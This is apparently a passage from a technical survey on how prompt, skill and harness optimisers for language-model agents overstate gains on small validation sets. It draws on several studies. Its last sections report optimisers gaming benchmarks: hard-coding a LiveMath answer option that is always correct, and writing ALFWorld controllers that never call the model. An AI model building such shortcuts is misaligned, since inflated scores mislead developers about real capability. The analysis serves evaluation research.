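The share $a$ also limits how far an edit can lower accuracy, so one that acts on 5% of new tasks cannot lower it by more than 5 points. Text that is always in the prompt has no such limit, because the model reads it on every task and even an irrelevant sentence can change the output. Xia and colleagues accordingly count guidance given at the start of every session as always acting. For an ordinary prompt, $a$ is 1 under both conditions, so any difference in gain comes from $g$.

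The split assumes matched random choices, which a developer usually can't arrange with a commercial model. It also applies only to one edit made to one version. Each edit changes the context in which later edits act, so a developer can't predict the effect of a whole skill by testing its rules separately and adding up the gains.

### Rescued and broken tasks

Besides breaking tasks, an edit can rescue tasks that the incumbent failed. Let $p$ be the incumbent's success rate, $\rho$ the share of its failures that the candidate rescues and $\beta$ the share of its successes that the candidate breaks. Failures make up $1-p$ of all tasks and successes make up $p$, so

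$$\Delta = (1-p)\,\rho - p\,\beta .$$

The gain is positive only if

$$\beta < \frac{1-p}{p}\,\rho .$$

At a success rate of 50%, the fraction is one, and the candidate may break successes at any rate below the rate at which it rescues failures. At 90%, the fraction is one ninth. The table applies both limits to an invented candidate that rescues 40% of failures and breaks 10% of successes:

| Incumbent's success rate | Limit on $\beta$ | Rescued per 100 tasks | Broken per 100 tasks | Net gain |
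|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 20 | 5 | +15 points |
| 90% | 4.4% | 4 | 9 | −5 points |

The candidate's two rates are the same in both rows. If a developer optimises a skill with a weak model and then gives it to a strong one, a large gain can turn into a loss because the strong model has fewer failures to rescue and more successes to break. In practice the rates would change too. The strong model's remaining failures are probably harder to rescue, which would make the result worse, but the model might also be better at ignoring bad advice. In one of Xia and colleagues' trials, a competing optimiser's harness rescued 12.7% of all runs on a new benchmark and broke 16.8%.

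Even a candidate that breaks nothing can gain at most $1-p$, which is 10 points when the incumbent scores 90%. Chance also affects the counts of rescued and broken tasks. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each task, a second run of the same prompt will, on average, appear to rescue 80% of the first run's failures and break 20% of its successes. Those rates lie exactly on the boundary between a gain and a loss, because the true gain is zero.

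### Equal scores and different behaviour

Skill A was truly better than skill B on the validation mix, so any rule that maximised the score had to choose it. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this kind of conflict a structural failure. They cite a skin lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink helped predict cancer in the data, but it would be missing when the classifier was used to help diagnose lesions.

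They focus instead on underspecification, which can cause failure without any such conflict. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that are equally accurate on held-out data from the training source. Some of those models may perform well under changed conditions. Choosing one of them would not lower validation accuracy, but the validation score does not distinguish them from the others.

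For example, one epidemic model has two unknowns, the rate at which infected people transmit the disease and the number of days they stay infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate equal to the transmission rate minus one divided by the infectious period. A transmission rate of 0.5 per day with four infectious days therefore gives the same early growth as 0.35 with ten. Early case counts cannot distinguish such pairs. D'Amour and colleagues show two pairs that fit the early data equally well but predict peaks orders of magnitude apart.

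They then trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed. On the ImageNet validation set, accuracy averaged 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, it averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. On images with altered brightness, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. None of the correlations between validation accuracy and accuracy on the corrupted images was distinguishable from zero.

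A weak correlation is less surprising when models' ordinary scores are almost identical, because luck could account for most of the small differences between those scores. D'Amour and colleagues tested whether luck also explained the differences under changed conditions, using photographs of the same kinds of object in unusual settings. The copies' accuracies varied more than random errors would explain on these photographs, but not on ordinary ImageNet images.

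In a medical genetics experiment, researchers built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic variants. Many variants nearly always occur together, so a model can use one in place of another with little effect on its accuracy. The models' performance in a British test population had a rank correlation of only 0.135 with their performance in a non-British one. The standard method for choosing variants did slightly better than random choices on the British data, but no better on the non-British data.

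Language models can differ in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to judge how similar two sentences are. The versions' test scores ranged from 0.87 to 0.90, but their use of gender stereotypes about professions varied far more. The correlation between a version's gender associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

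### Choosing a model for an unseen domain

Researchers in domain generalisation train a model on data from several sources, called domains, and test it on an unseen domain. For example, they might train on photographs, paintings and sketches, and test on cartoons. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) points out that this makes it hard to choose a model's settings, because there is no validation set from the test domain. Any substitute rests on an assumption about how the new domain relates to the old ones.

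Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways to choose among 20 random settings of each training algorithm. The first uses held-out examples from the training domains and assumes that the test domain is similar to them. The second leaves out each training domain in turn and picks the settings with the best average score on the omitted domains, which assumes that the training and test domains come from a common population. The third uses examples from the test domain itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider it a fair benchmark method, but it helps to show whether the search produced better models than the ones the other two methods chose.

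The table gives percentage accuracy on the test domains. Ordinary training minimises the average error over the training examples. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) searches for features for which the same classifier works best in every domain. Colored MNIST is a set of handwritten digits in which the relation between colour and label changes between domains.

| Data used to choose settings | Ordinary training, average of seven data sets | IRM on Colored MNIST |
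|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 67.0 | 51.8 |
| Each training domain left out in turn | 63.8 | 36.3 |
| Test domain | 68.9 | 70.2 |

With IRM on Colored MNIST, the search found settings that reached about 70% accuracy, but selection on the training domains did not choose them. The equivalent for a prompt optimiser would be rejecting the revision that transfers best.

The size of the problem depended on what had changed. With ordinary training, choosing on the test domain beat choosing on the training domains by an average of 1.9 points, mostly because of Colored MNIST and a set of wildlife photographs from different locations. On four of the other five sets, the two methods were within half a point of each other. Choosing by leaving out one domain at a time did worse than choosing on the training domains, again mainly because of Colored MNIST. Adding variety to a validation set doesn't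 help if that variety differs from the later change.

*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) later warned that information about the test domain may leak into the evaluation. It also notes that the standard definition of domain generalization does not address pretrained weights. The same doubt applies to language models, because their training text may include much of what a developer regards as new.

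### When accuracy moves together

Despite these failures, much evidence indicates that ordinary accuracy often predicts accuracy under changed conditions. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. They tested each on held-out data from the same source as its training data and on shifted data, such as a newly collected version of the test set or satellite images from later years.

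When each model's accuracy on the shifted data was plotted against its accuracy on the original data, the points fell close to a straight line for most pairs of data sets. The plots used a probit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The line explained 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models when the shifted data came from a new version of the image benchmark CIFAR-10, and 98.4% among 162 models on satellite images. Models were usually less accurate on the shifted data, but those that did better on the original data also did better on the shifted data. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line.

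Miller and colleagues conclude that, where such a trend holds, choosing the best model for the shifted data reduces to choosing the best one on the original data. Under their definition of an approximate trend, every model's shifted accuracy is within $\alpha$ of an increasing function of its original accuracy. The chosen model may fall $\alpha$ below the curve and the best one on the shifted data may lie $\alpha$ above it, so the chosen model's shifted accuracy is at most $2\alpha$ below the best. They conjecture that $\alpha$ is one point for several of their pairs, which would limit the loss to 2 points.

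The trend linking accuracy on the original data to accuracy on changed data did not hold for images of tissue from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Models with 95% accuracy on the original hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. The trend was also weak when the researchers added random noise to each pixel of CIFAR-10 images. A line fitted to the models' accuracies explained 44% of the variation, compared with 93% when the noise had the same statistical structure as the images.

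Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, later found cases in which models with higher accuracy on the original data did worse on shifted data. Selecting models by their original accuracy in these cases necessarily misses those that do best on the shifted data. They add that studies which select models this way also miss the pattern, because they never examine the models that would reveal it.

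The positive and negative results are compatible because Miller and colleagues compared models with widely different accuracies, while D'Amour and colleagues compared models with nearly equal accuracies. A strong trend can hold across the whole range even when the order among the top models is almost arbitrary.

### What would have to hold for prompts

All these experiments varied the weights of trained models, not the text of prompts, so the results carry over only under further conditions.

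The reassuring trend justifies a choice only if the candidates' true accuracies differ by more than the scatter around the trend line. A gap that large is plausible when a detailed prompt replaces a one-line instruction and gains 20 points. It is much less plausible between two late revisions that differ by one point, and that comparison often decides which version the program delivers.

For the validation ranking to hold under changed conditions, the change must also be unrelated to whatever gave the winner its higher score. Miller and colleagues prove that, in a simple model of classification, accuracy before and after a shift follows a near-linear trend if the direction of the shift is independent of the classifier. The trend can disappear if an adversary who knows the classifiers chooses the shift. Prompts can run into the same problem without an adversary. An optimiser may have kept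 a rule because it suits one benchmark's grader, and switching to another grader then removes the advantage that got the prompt selected.

Finally, the trend has to hold among prompts for the same model. Miller and colleagues found that classifiers trained on ImageNet and applied to CIFAR-10 without further training followed a different trend line from classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, and lost less accuracy on the new version of the test set. A general starting prompt and one revised on the feedback tasks might differ similarly, with part of the revised prompt's validation gain lost under other conditions.

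Underspecification matters only if prompts with equal validation scores behave differently under the new conditions. Those differences may be smaller than the ones between separately trained networks, because the prompts run on the same model weights. But one added rule can change how an agent handles a whole class of tasks, and if the validation set doesn't include that class, the prompts with and without the rule will get the same validation score.

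## Experiments that score selected prompts on large held-out sets

To check for inflated scores and wrong choices, Hu and Tang ran both selected and rejected prompts on hundreds of tasks not used in the search.

In the main experiments, a Qwen model repeatedly rewrote its own instruction for one of three benchmarks. In TREC, the model gives each question one of 50 labels. In Banking77, it gives each message from a bank customer one of 77 intents. GSM8K consists of grade-school mathematics problems. Each run started from a single sentence, such as "Classify the question." In every round, the model was given its current instruction, a description of the task and four failures, and wrote four new versions. The best one replaced the current instruction if it scored higher on the validation set, which stayed the same for all 20 rounds. A separate set of 600 held-out tasks measured the true gain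 of a rewrite with a standard error of 1.5 to 2 points.

### Most rewrites after the first do harm

In one group of runs, Hu and Tang scored every rewrite, including the rejected ones, on the held-out tasks. The table shows the share of rewrites that improved on the current instruction. Each first-round percentage is based on at most eight rewrites.

| Writer | Solver | Benchmark | First round | Later rounds | Average effect in later rounds |
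|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | same | TREC | 100% | 8% | −13.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | same | Banking77 | 0% | 4% | −10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | same | GSM8K | 0% | 39% | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | same | TREC | 100% | 15% | −7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | same | Banking77 | 25% | 38% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | TREC | 75% | 9% | −11.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | same | TREC | 100% | 7% | −9.8 |

Between 4% and 39% of the later rewrites helped, depending on the setting. Having a larger model write them made little difference. On TREC, 9% of later rewrites helped when the 14B model wrote for the 1.5B model, and 8% helped when the 1.5B model wrote its own.

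Hu and Tang also used these runs to measure how much of a winner's lead holds up on new tasks. They repeatedly split the 600 tasks in two, picked each round's best rewrite by its score on one part, and scored it again on the other. When they picked on 16 tasks, the winner's lead over the average rewrite on the other part was between 1% and 51% of its lead on those 16, depending on the setting. Their selection model, which assumes that true gains are normally distributed, predicted this ratio to within 0.06 on average.

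### Larger validation sets in the pre-registered runs

The exploratory runs had a flaw. The writer's four failures came from the validation set, so a larger set also gave the writer a wider range of examples. For the main study, Hu and Tang drew the failures from a separate pool of 256 tasks, so that the size of the validation set affected only the scoring. They also drew 600 new held-out tasks and wrote down their hypotheses and tests before the first run. Each row of the table averages eight runs that used greedy acceptance:

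| Model and benchmark | Held-out gain with 16 / 64 / 256 validation tasks | Inflation of the final score with 16 / 64 / 256 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 / 18.5 / 24.2 | 17.3 / 8.0 / 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 / 19.8 / 20.4 | 16.6 / 5.4 / 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 / 0.0 / −0.5 | 13.2 / 5.3 / 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 / −1.1 / 3.1 | 19.6 / 12.2 / 4.9 |

The final validation score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 tasks and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The reduction in this error was statistically significant in three of the four settings, but not on Banking77 (p = 0.058).

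On TREC, the small sets also led to worse choices. The 1.5B model gained 10.5 points more on held-out tasks with 256 validation tasks than with 16, and the 7B model gained 6.4 points more. The writer got the same kind of feedback with both set sizes, so the difference came from which rewrites the loop kept. This difference is the combined effect of 20 rounds, because a bad choice in one round also gives the writer a worse instruction to revise in the next.

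On GSM8K, the larger set's advantage was 1.6 points with a standard error of 2.2, which is compatible with no effect. On Banking77, the loops did not improve held-out accuracy at any set size. Few of the 1.5B model's rewrites helped there, so even a perfect selection rule could have done little more than keep the starting instruction. With 16 tasks, the Banking77 loops raised their validation scores by 12.5 points, but held-out accuracy fell by 0.6. Three earlier runs had shown a 5.4-point loss, which the eight new runs did not reproduce.

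Over the four settings, 19 of the 69 rewrites accepted on 16 tasks (28%) lowered held-out accuracy, as did 49 of the 150 accepted on 256 tasks (33%). The larger set did not reduce the share of accepted rewrites that were harmful, but it did reduce the share that lowered accuracy by at least 1.8 points, from 13 of 69 (19%) to 17 of 150 (11%). Many of the smaller losses are within the error of the held-out measurement and may not be real.

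For comparison with the loops on TREC, Hu and Tang wrote an instruction by hand that defined all 50 labels. It raised the 7B model's accuracy by 17 points, slightly less than the loops did with 256 tasks, and barely helped the 1.5B model. When the 14B model wrote prompts for the 1.5B model, held-out accuracy rose by 26 points with 16 validation tasks and 33 with 256. The final validation score with 16 tasks was still 22 points too high, so better proposals raised accuracy without making that score more reliable.

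### Starting from a competent instruction

Qwen3.5-4B, a newer model, gained 37 to 39 points on TREC from a one-sentence instruction at every validation set size, and nearly all of the gain came from the first rewrite. A gain that large is easy to detect on 16 tasks.

Developers often start from a prompt that already works. To imitate this, Hu and Tang restarted the optimisation loop from the final instruction of an earlier run. They chose that instruction without looking at its held-out score. On TREC, only 5% of rewrites improved on the instruction they were meant to replace. On Banking77, 45% did, but only 5% by more than 2 points.

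Over eight runs with 16 validation tasks, the loops' validation scores rose by 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while their held-out scores changed by −1.5 and +0.2. With 256 tasks, validation scores rose by 6.0 and 3.6 points, and held-out scores rose by 4.6 and 2.0.

The overstatement is clear, but the evidence that the larger set led to better choices is weaker. Hu and Tang planned four runs and added four more after seeing the results. Neither group of four runs showed a significant difference in held-out gains on its own, and Hu and Tang treat the combined test as exploratory.

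### GEPA and MIPROv2

Hu and Tang then ran GEPA from a one-sentence instruction, with Qwen3.5-4B doing the tasks and Qwen3.8-27B writing revisions. They compared runs after the same number of calls, where a call runs one version of the program on one task. After 1,000 calls with 16 validation tasks, GEPA had raised the validation score on Banking77 by 18.8 points, but the held-out score by only 1.2. On GSM8K, where the starting program was already 95% accurate, the validation score rose by 6.2 points while the held-out score fell by 0.9.

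By then, however, the runs with 256 validation tasks had found only three candidates. Hu and Tang therefore extended the comparison to 2,250 calls. Each row averages five runs:

| Benchmark | Validation tasks | Programs in the pool | Gain on validation | Held-out gain | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 16 | 91 | 45.0 | 18.5 | 26.5 |
| TREC | 64 | 32 | 26.6 | 20.4 | 6.2 |
| TREC | 256 | 9 | 17.0 | 19.0 | −1.9 |
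| Banking77 | 16 | 91 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 18.8 |
| Banking77 | 64 | 32 | 11.2 | 1.3 | 10.0 |
| Banking77 | 256 | 9 | 4.5 | 0.8 | 3.7 |

Increasing the number of validation tasks from 16 to 256 almost eliminated the validation score's overstatement of the gain, but did not increase the held-out gain. The difference in held-out gain was +0.5 points on TREC and −2.8 on Banking77, with standard errors of 2.5 and 1.6. With 16 tasks, GEPA's validation score was a very poor guide to how much the program had improved, but the program was about as good as the one produced with 256.

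The selection model predicted an overstatement of 14.1 points for the TREC runs with 16 tasks, about half the actual figure. The model assumes the pool is an ordinary sample of candidates, but GEPA uses validation scores to choose the parents of later candidates, so lucky scores can accumulate in the pool before the final choice.

Starting from a strong program did not help. With 16 validation tasks, GEPA raised the validation score by 25 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the held-out score rose by 1.6 points on TREC and 4.1 points on Banking77.

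MIPROv2 gives a cleaner test of selection because it writes its instructions before the search starts. In Hu and Tang's runs, it had the same 16 instructions to choose from with either size of validation set (15 of the 16 in one run). It ran 24 trials, each testing one instruction on the whole set. On TREC, the validation gains were almost the same, at 11.2 points with 16 tasks and 12.1 with 256. The held-out gains were 5.8 and 11.4 points, and the larger set did better in all five pairs of runs. The runs with 16 tasks had better instructions available but did not select them.

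On Banking77, MIPROv2 with 16 tasks returned programs that were on average 1.6 points worse than the starting program, while the validation scores showed a 5-point gain. In three of the ten runs with 16 tasks, between six and nine candidates tied for the top score, and MIPROv2 returned the first of them, which was the starting program.

### More tasks for each candidate, or more candidates

The GEPA and MIPROv2 results seem to conflict on whether a larger validation set leads to a better program because Hu and Tang held different things fixed. Both MIPROv2 conditions ran 24 trials, so the larger set used 16 times as many calls. The GEPA runs all had the same number of calls, so a larger set left fewer for search. The proposer wrote about 107 revisions per run with 16 validation tasks, and ten or fewer with 256. The smaller set therefore gave GEPA more programs to choose from, but its scores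 were a less reliable basis for choosing among them.

In the selection model's earlier example, which uses invented values, dividing 1,024 evaluations among 16 candidates, with 64 tasks each, gives the winner a true lead of 3.9 points, compared with 2.8 points for four candidates and 3.3 for 64. The best split depends on how much the candidates really differ. If they differ widely, a few tasks are enough to find a good one, so it is better to use the evaluations to test more candidates.

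This calculation covers one round. In a real search, later revisions build on earlier ones, so using more, smaller rounds may bring extra benefit, or extra harm if the loop keeps accepting bad revisions. Hu and Tang split 256 evaluations per round in several ways on TREC. In one comparison with the 1.5B model, the gain was 24.2 points from scoring eight candidates on 32 tasks each, and 14 to 17 points from the other splits. But each split had only two runs, and the differences were within the normal variation between runs.

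The balance matters most when calls are scarce. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, studied searches with about 250 calls. Their optimiser, BudgetAPO, first runs the starting prompt on 16 tasks and measures the standard deviation $\hat{\sigma}$ of the scores. It then chooses the number of tasks $s$ that would give a prompt's average score a standard error of 10 points:

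$$s = \left(\frac{\hat{\sigma}}{0.10}\right)^2 .$$

The result is never below 10 tasks, and it can't exceed 25 because scores lie between 0 and 1. BudgetAPO uses the same $s$ tasks, the slice, for feedback and for selection. With a budget of $B$ calls and $k$ candidates per round, the number of rounds is

$$T = \left\lfloor \frac{B - 16 - s}{k\,s} \right\rfloor .$$

With 250 calls and two candidates per round, a slice of 10 tasks allows 11 rounds and a slice of 25 allows four.

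At this budget, GEPA returned the starting prompt in 86% of 105 runs. Its first pass over the validation set, which had 300 tasks on most of the benchmarks, could use every call before GEPA tested any revisions. This result is mainly evidence against using such a large set with so few calls. GEPA was able to search with 16 validation tasks in Hu and Tang's runs.

Liu and colleagues also varied the target standard error. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the returned prompts scored 71.6% with the default of 10 points, 70.3% with 5 points and 69.2% with 15 or 20. Almost all of the default's advantage comes from HotpotQA, where it scored 9 to 13 points higher than the alternatives. Averaged over the other six benchmarks, the four settings scored within 0.7 points of one another. HotpotQA scores also ranged from 57% to 76% when Liu and colleagues changed other optimiser settings, so the experiment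 does not establish which slice size is best.

### How well the validation ranking holds

Liu and colleagues scored rejected prompts as well as selected ones. They took one BudgetAPO run for each of 35 combinations of model and benchmark, and tested 9 to 13 prompts from each run on 40 held-out tasks. The median rank correlation between the slice scores and the held-out scores was 0.20, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The selected prompt scored a median of 1.7 points above the average of the tested prompts, and was above that average in 24 of the 35 runs.

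The weak correlation suggests that the optimiser often passed over a better prompt, but 40 tasks are too few to identify it. Noise in either set of scores lowers the correlation, even if the prompts truly differ. Suppose the candidate-specific variance per task is 0.05, as in the earlier example, and the slice has 15 tasks. The expected correlation is about 0.5 if the prompts' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points, and about 0.16 if it is 2 points. The observed correlation is closer to the 2-point case, in which most of the prompts are about equally good. If that is the case here, many of the optimiser's choices were wrong but lost little accuracy.

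Two of the runs that Liu and colleagues report in detail also show the difference between inflation and overstatement. On HotpotQA, the slice score rose 24.5 points and the test score rose 18.3. On CollIE, a benchmark of writing tasks with strict constraints, the slice score rose 26.1 points, from 56.5% to 82.6%, while the test score rose 9 points, from 67.5% to 76.5%. The final CollIE prompt scored about 6 points higher on the slice than on the test set, but the starting prompt scored 11 points lower, so most of the overstatement came from an unlucky starting score.

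Researchers can measure the loss from a wrong choice as regret in hindsight, which is the highest score any candidate gets on held-out tasks minus the selected candidate's score on the same tasks. This tends to overstate the regret, because chance inflates the highest score (the winner's curse).

Suppose a judge model reads ten versions of a harness and picks one without seeing any test scores. Researchers then run all ten on 50 tasks, and the best version solves 14 points more than the judge's pick. That is a difference of seven tasks. If all ten versions were equally good and any two of them disagreed on a fifth of the tasks, $e_\eta$ would be 4.5 points and the average apparent regret would be

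$$\kappa_{10}\, e_\eta \approx 1.54 \times 4.5 \approx 6.9 \text{ points}.$$

Half of the 14 points could therefore appear even if all the candidates were equally good. The bias comes from taking the highest score on the 50 tasks afterwards, so using a judge does not avoid it. With 600 tasks and the same assumptions, the apparent regret would be 2 points. Researchers can remove the bias by picking the best candidate on one half of the held-out tasks and measuring its lead over the judge's choice on the other half.

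Hu and Tang calculated regret for GEPA after 1,000 calls, using up to 12 programs from each run. On TREC with 16 validation tasks, regret was 4.9 points with a standard error of 1.9. This is more than the bias is expected to produce on 600 tasks, although the uncertainty is large. Hu and Tang tested only about a quarter of the pool in those runs, so the best program may have been better still. With 16 tasks, the longer search found better programs than the one it returned, so GEPA probably made some wrong choices even though its held-out gains were equal with small and large validation sets.

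On GSM8K, the average regret was 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 points for the three sizes of validation set. The programs GEPA returned were worse than the starting program by the same average amounts. Since the starting program was among those tested, none of the tested revisions beat it, to within rounding.

### Studies that compare the starting and returned prompts

Testing only the starting prompt and the one the optimiser returned can show whether the returned prompt is worse, but not whether a rejected revision was better than both.

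In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) used GEPA to improve two prompts of an agent that searches a collection of documents and writes reports with citations. Language models judged each report, which received a reward between 0 and 1. The feedback and validation sets had 24 tasks each, the test set had 500, and no topic appeared in more than one set.

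The average reward rose from 0.672 to 0.874 on the validation set, a gain of 0.202, and from 0.702 to 0.781 on the test set, a gain of 0.079. The test gain has a 95% confidence interval of 0.051 to 0.107, so the returned prompts were better than the starting ones. The validation gain exceeded the test gain by 0.123. Judging by the width of that interval, a gain measured on 24 tasks has a standard error of about 0.065, so a gap this large is not surprising when the best of six revisions is selected. Lumer and colleagues also attribute the gap to selection on a small sample with a noisy judge.

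In their result, the selected revision's score was inflated, but the revision was still better than no change. It is unclear whether it was the best of the revisions, because the runner-up's validation reward of 0.867 was only 0.007 lower, and 24 tasks are too few to distinguish two versions that close.

In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) tested prompts for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini on law, general knowledge, instruction following, mathematics and privacy. GPT-5 wrote up to three revisions per run. The validation sets had 14 to 32 tasks and the test sets had 30 to 66. In the seventeen runs that returned a revised prompt, scores rose by an average of 7.9 points on validation and 5.2 on test.

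The overstatement of 2.7 points is small compared with Hu and Tang's results for similar validation sets, partly because of the set-up. Each run had at most three candidates, and eight runs returned the last revision instead of the one with the best validation score. In one of these, a revision scored 68.4% on validation, but the run returned a later one that scored 52.6%. Not selecting the highest score reduces the winner's curse. However, GPT-5 saw validation tasks from the second round on, which can increase the overstatement by raising the validation score without improving the prompt.

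In three runs, the validation score rose while the test score fell by one task, which is too small a drop to show that the choice was wrong. In two other runs, the returned prompt scored 4 points lower than the starting prompt on validation but solved one or two more test tasks. The program returned these prompts because it excluded the starting prompt once it had a revision. A strict validation gate would have rejected both, although their gains on the test may also be due to chance.

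Mitra and Mahmud also counted rescued and broken tasks, and found that many individual results often changed even when the net change was small. On a legal benchmark about hearsay evidence, the returned prompt for GPT-4.1 Mini rescued seven test tasks and broke six. On general knowledge questions, the prompts for GPT-4o-mini rescued 31 and broke 23. Some of these changes are random, since the models sometimes answered differently when given the same prompt again. A user who relied on the tasks that broke might prefer the starting prompt, even though the returned one has a higher average.

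The largest apparent failure is in *MAGE* (Singh, 2026), a study of how the components of a prompt optimiser interact. Singh reimplemented GEPA and ran it with GPT-4o-mini on hard arithmetic problems, using 30 for training and 50 for testing. Over five runs, the returned prompts averaged 34.0% on the test problems, while the starting prompt scored 62.4%. A fixed prompt with step-by-step guidance, which needed no training problems, scored 70.0%. Taken at face value, these results mean the optimiser should have returned the starting prompt, which scored 28 points higher than the prompts it chose.

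The result is hard to interpret for two reasons. The split has no separate validation set, so the experiment does not test the usual procedure of selecting on tasks that the proposer has not seen. The starting prompt also scored 62.4% on the test problems but only about 33% on the 30 training problems, a gap of more than three standard errors for a set that size. The two sets may differ in difficulty, or the program may have scored them differently. Singh attributes the loss to overfitting on a small training set. On a second benchmark, of logic problems, the returned prompts averaged 79.2%, the same as the starting prompt. In Hu and Tang's experiments with the DSPy version of GEPA, the worst average result was a loss of 0.9 points.

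## Audits of what the selected variants have learned

A held-out score can show that a selected prompt, skill or harness does better than the one it replaced, but not why. To look for the reason, researchers can read what the optimiser wrote, switch parts of it off and run it again. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this for 25 combinations of optimiser, benchmark and model in *Harness-Delta Attribution*.

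They used three optimisers: SkillOpt; Meta-Harness, which rewrites harness code; and Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), which edits prompts, tools, skills and memory. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the changes in every run. The models that did the tasks ranged from a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters to Opus 4.8.

### Splitting a gain into three parts

Let $S(H)$ be the average score of harness $H$ on the feedback set, $H_0$ the starting harness and $\hat{H}$ the evolved one. The gain to explain is $\Delta S = S(\hat{H}) - S(H_0)$. Ding and colleagues split it as follows:

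1. They test whether the gain is statistically significant, and stop if it is not.
2. They give the starting harness as much computation per task as the evolved one uses. If the evolved harness makes ten times as many model calls, for example, the starting harness may answer each question ten times and return the most common answer. This version is $H_0^{\text{scale}}$.
3. An analysis agent, working from a written procedure, searches the evolved harness for parts that exploit a pattern in the benchmark, such as constant answers, lookup tables or thresholds fitted to the feedback tasks. It disables each one with the smallest change that works, which gives a neutralised copy, $\hat{H}^{\text{neutral}}$.
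4. They score both versions and take three differences.

$$T = S(H_0^{\text{scale}}) - S(H_0), \qquad O = S(\hat{H}) - S(\hat{H}^{\text{neutral}}), \qquad G = S(\hat{H}^{\text{neutral}}) - S(H_0^{\text{scale}})$$

The total gain, $\Delta S$, is the sum of three parts. $T$ is the gain that extra computation alone reproduces, $O$ is the gain from the detected shortcuts, which Ding and colleagues call overfitting, and $G$ is the remainder. Suppose the starting harness solves 40% of tasks and the evolved one 80%, while the starting harness with equal compute solves 50% and the neutralised copy 58%. Of the 40-point gain, $T$ is 10 points, $O$ is 22 and $G$ is 8.

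In 21 of the 25 settings the gain was significant. On average, overfitting explained 54% of it and extra compute 14%, and together they explained more than half in 14 settings. Averaging the published results by benchmark shows how much the answer depends on the tasks:

| Benchmark | Settings | Overfitting | Extra compute | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveMath, multiple-choice questions on research mathematics | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
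| ALFWorld, simulated household tasks | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| CREATE, finding creative associations | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing software | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

LiveMath and ALFWorld supply 13 of the 21 settings. Weighting each benchmark equally would give averages of 44% for overfitting and 22% for extra compute. The headline figures therefore describe this collection of benchmarks and are not a general rate for harness optimisation.

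### One answer option in LiveMath

Many LiveMath questions include the same answer option, which is that another option is right but "a stronger result can be proven." This option appears in 21 of the 35 feedback questions and is correct every time. Picking it whenever it appears gets 60% of the feedback questions right without any mathematics.

All three optimisers found this pattern. For the 0.8B model, Meta-Harness wrote code that searches the options for the phrase and returns the matching one without calling the model. SkillOpt's skill includes an instruction to treat the option as the default answer, and AHE added an instruction to the system prompt to choose it whenever a stronger true statement exists. Overfitting explained 57% to 100% of the gain in the seven LiveMath settings.

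The test set does not expose the shortcut, because the option also appears in 53 of its 124 questions and is again always correct. The harness for the 0.8B model answered all 53 correctly but only 22 of the other 71, so its accuracy is 60% on the whole test set and 31% on the questions without the option.

The option also appears in the validation questions, so a candidate with the shortcut really is more accurate on tasks from that source, and a larger validation set would only confirm its lead. Choosing that candidate is a mistake if the developer wants a model that can do mathematics, or if the next set of questions doesn't include the option.

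Ding and colleagues used Yang and colleagues' split of LiveMath into 35 feedback, 18 validation and 124 test questions. SkillOpt's published gains on that benchmark may therefore come partly from the shortcut, although Ding and colleagues used different models and did not audit the original skills. The shortcut also complicates comparisons between optimisers, because an optimiser that exploits it more will look better at improving mathematical reasoning.

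### Controllers that never call the model

Meta-Harness produced harnesses for five Qwen models on ALFWorld. All five solved every game in the feedback set, but Ding and colleagues attributed 98% of the gains to overfitting. For the two smallest models, the harness had become an ordinary program that plays the game without calling the language model.

The controller for the 0.8B model grew from 66 lines of code to 503. It matches the task description against fixed templates and looks up where each of 47 kinds of object is likely to be. It then follows a recipe, such as taking an object to the fridge to cool it or to the microwave to heat it. The harnesses for some of the larger models contain similar knowledge in prompts and rules.

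This controller solved 93.3% of the 120 test games, even though Ding and colleagues had kept three of the six task types out of the feedback set. It has a recipe for cooling an object, which was one of the three excluded types. The proposer had no access to individual validation games, so it had probably learned the recipe beforehand. Ding and colleagues suggest that Opus 4.8 had learned about this well-known benchmark in training and wrote that knowledge into the controller's code.

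A developer who only needs to win ALFWorld games might be happy with such a controller, which is cheap to run and works on new games. Its score is only slightly inflated, and there is no obviously better choice for that purpose. Ding and colleagues expect it to fail after small changes to the environment because it relies on exact wording and fixed rules. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the code and did not test the controller on altered games.

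### Where the attribution depends on judgement

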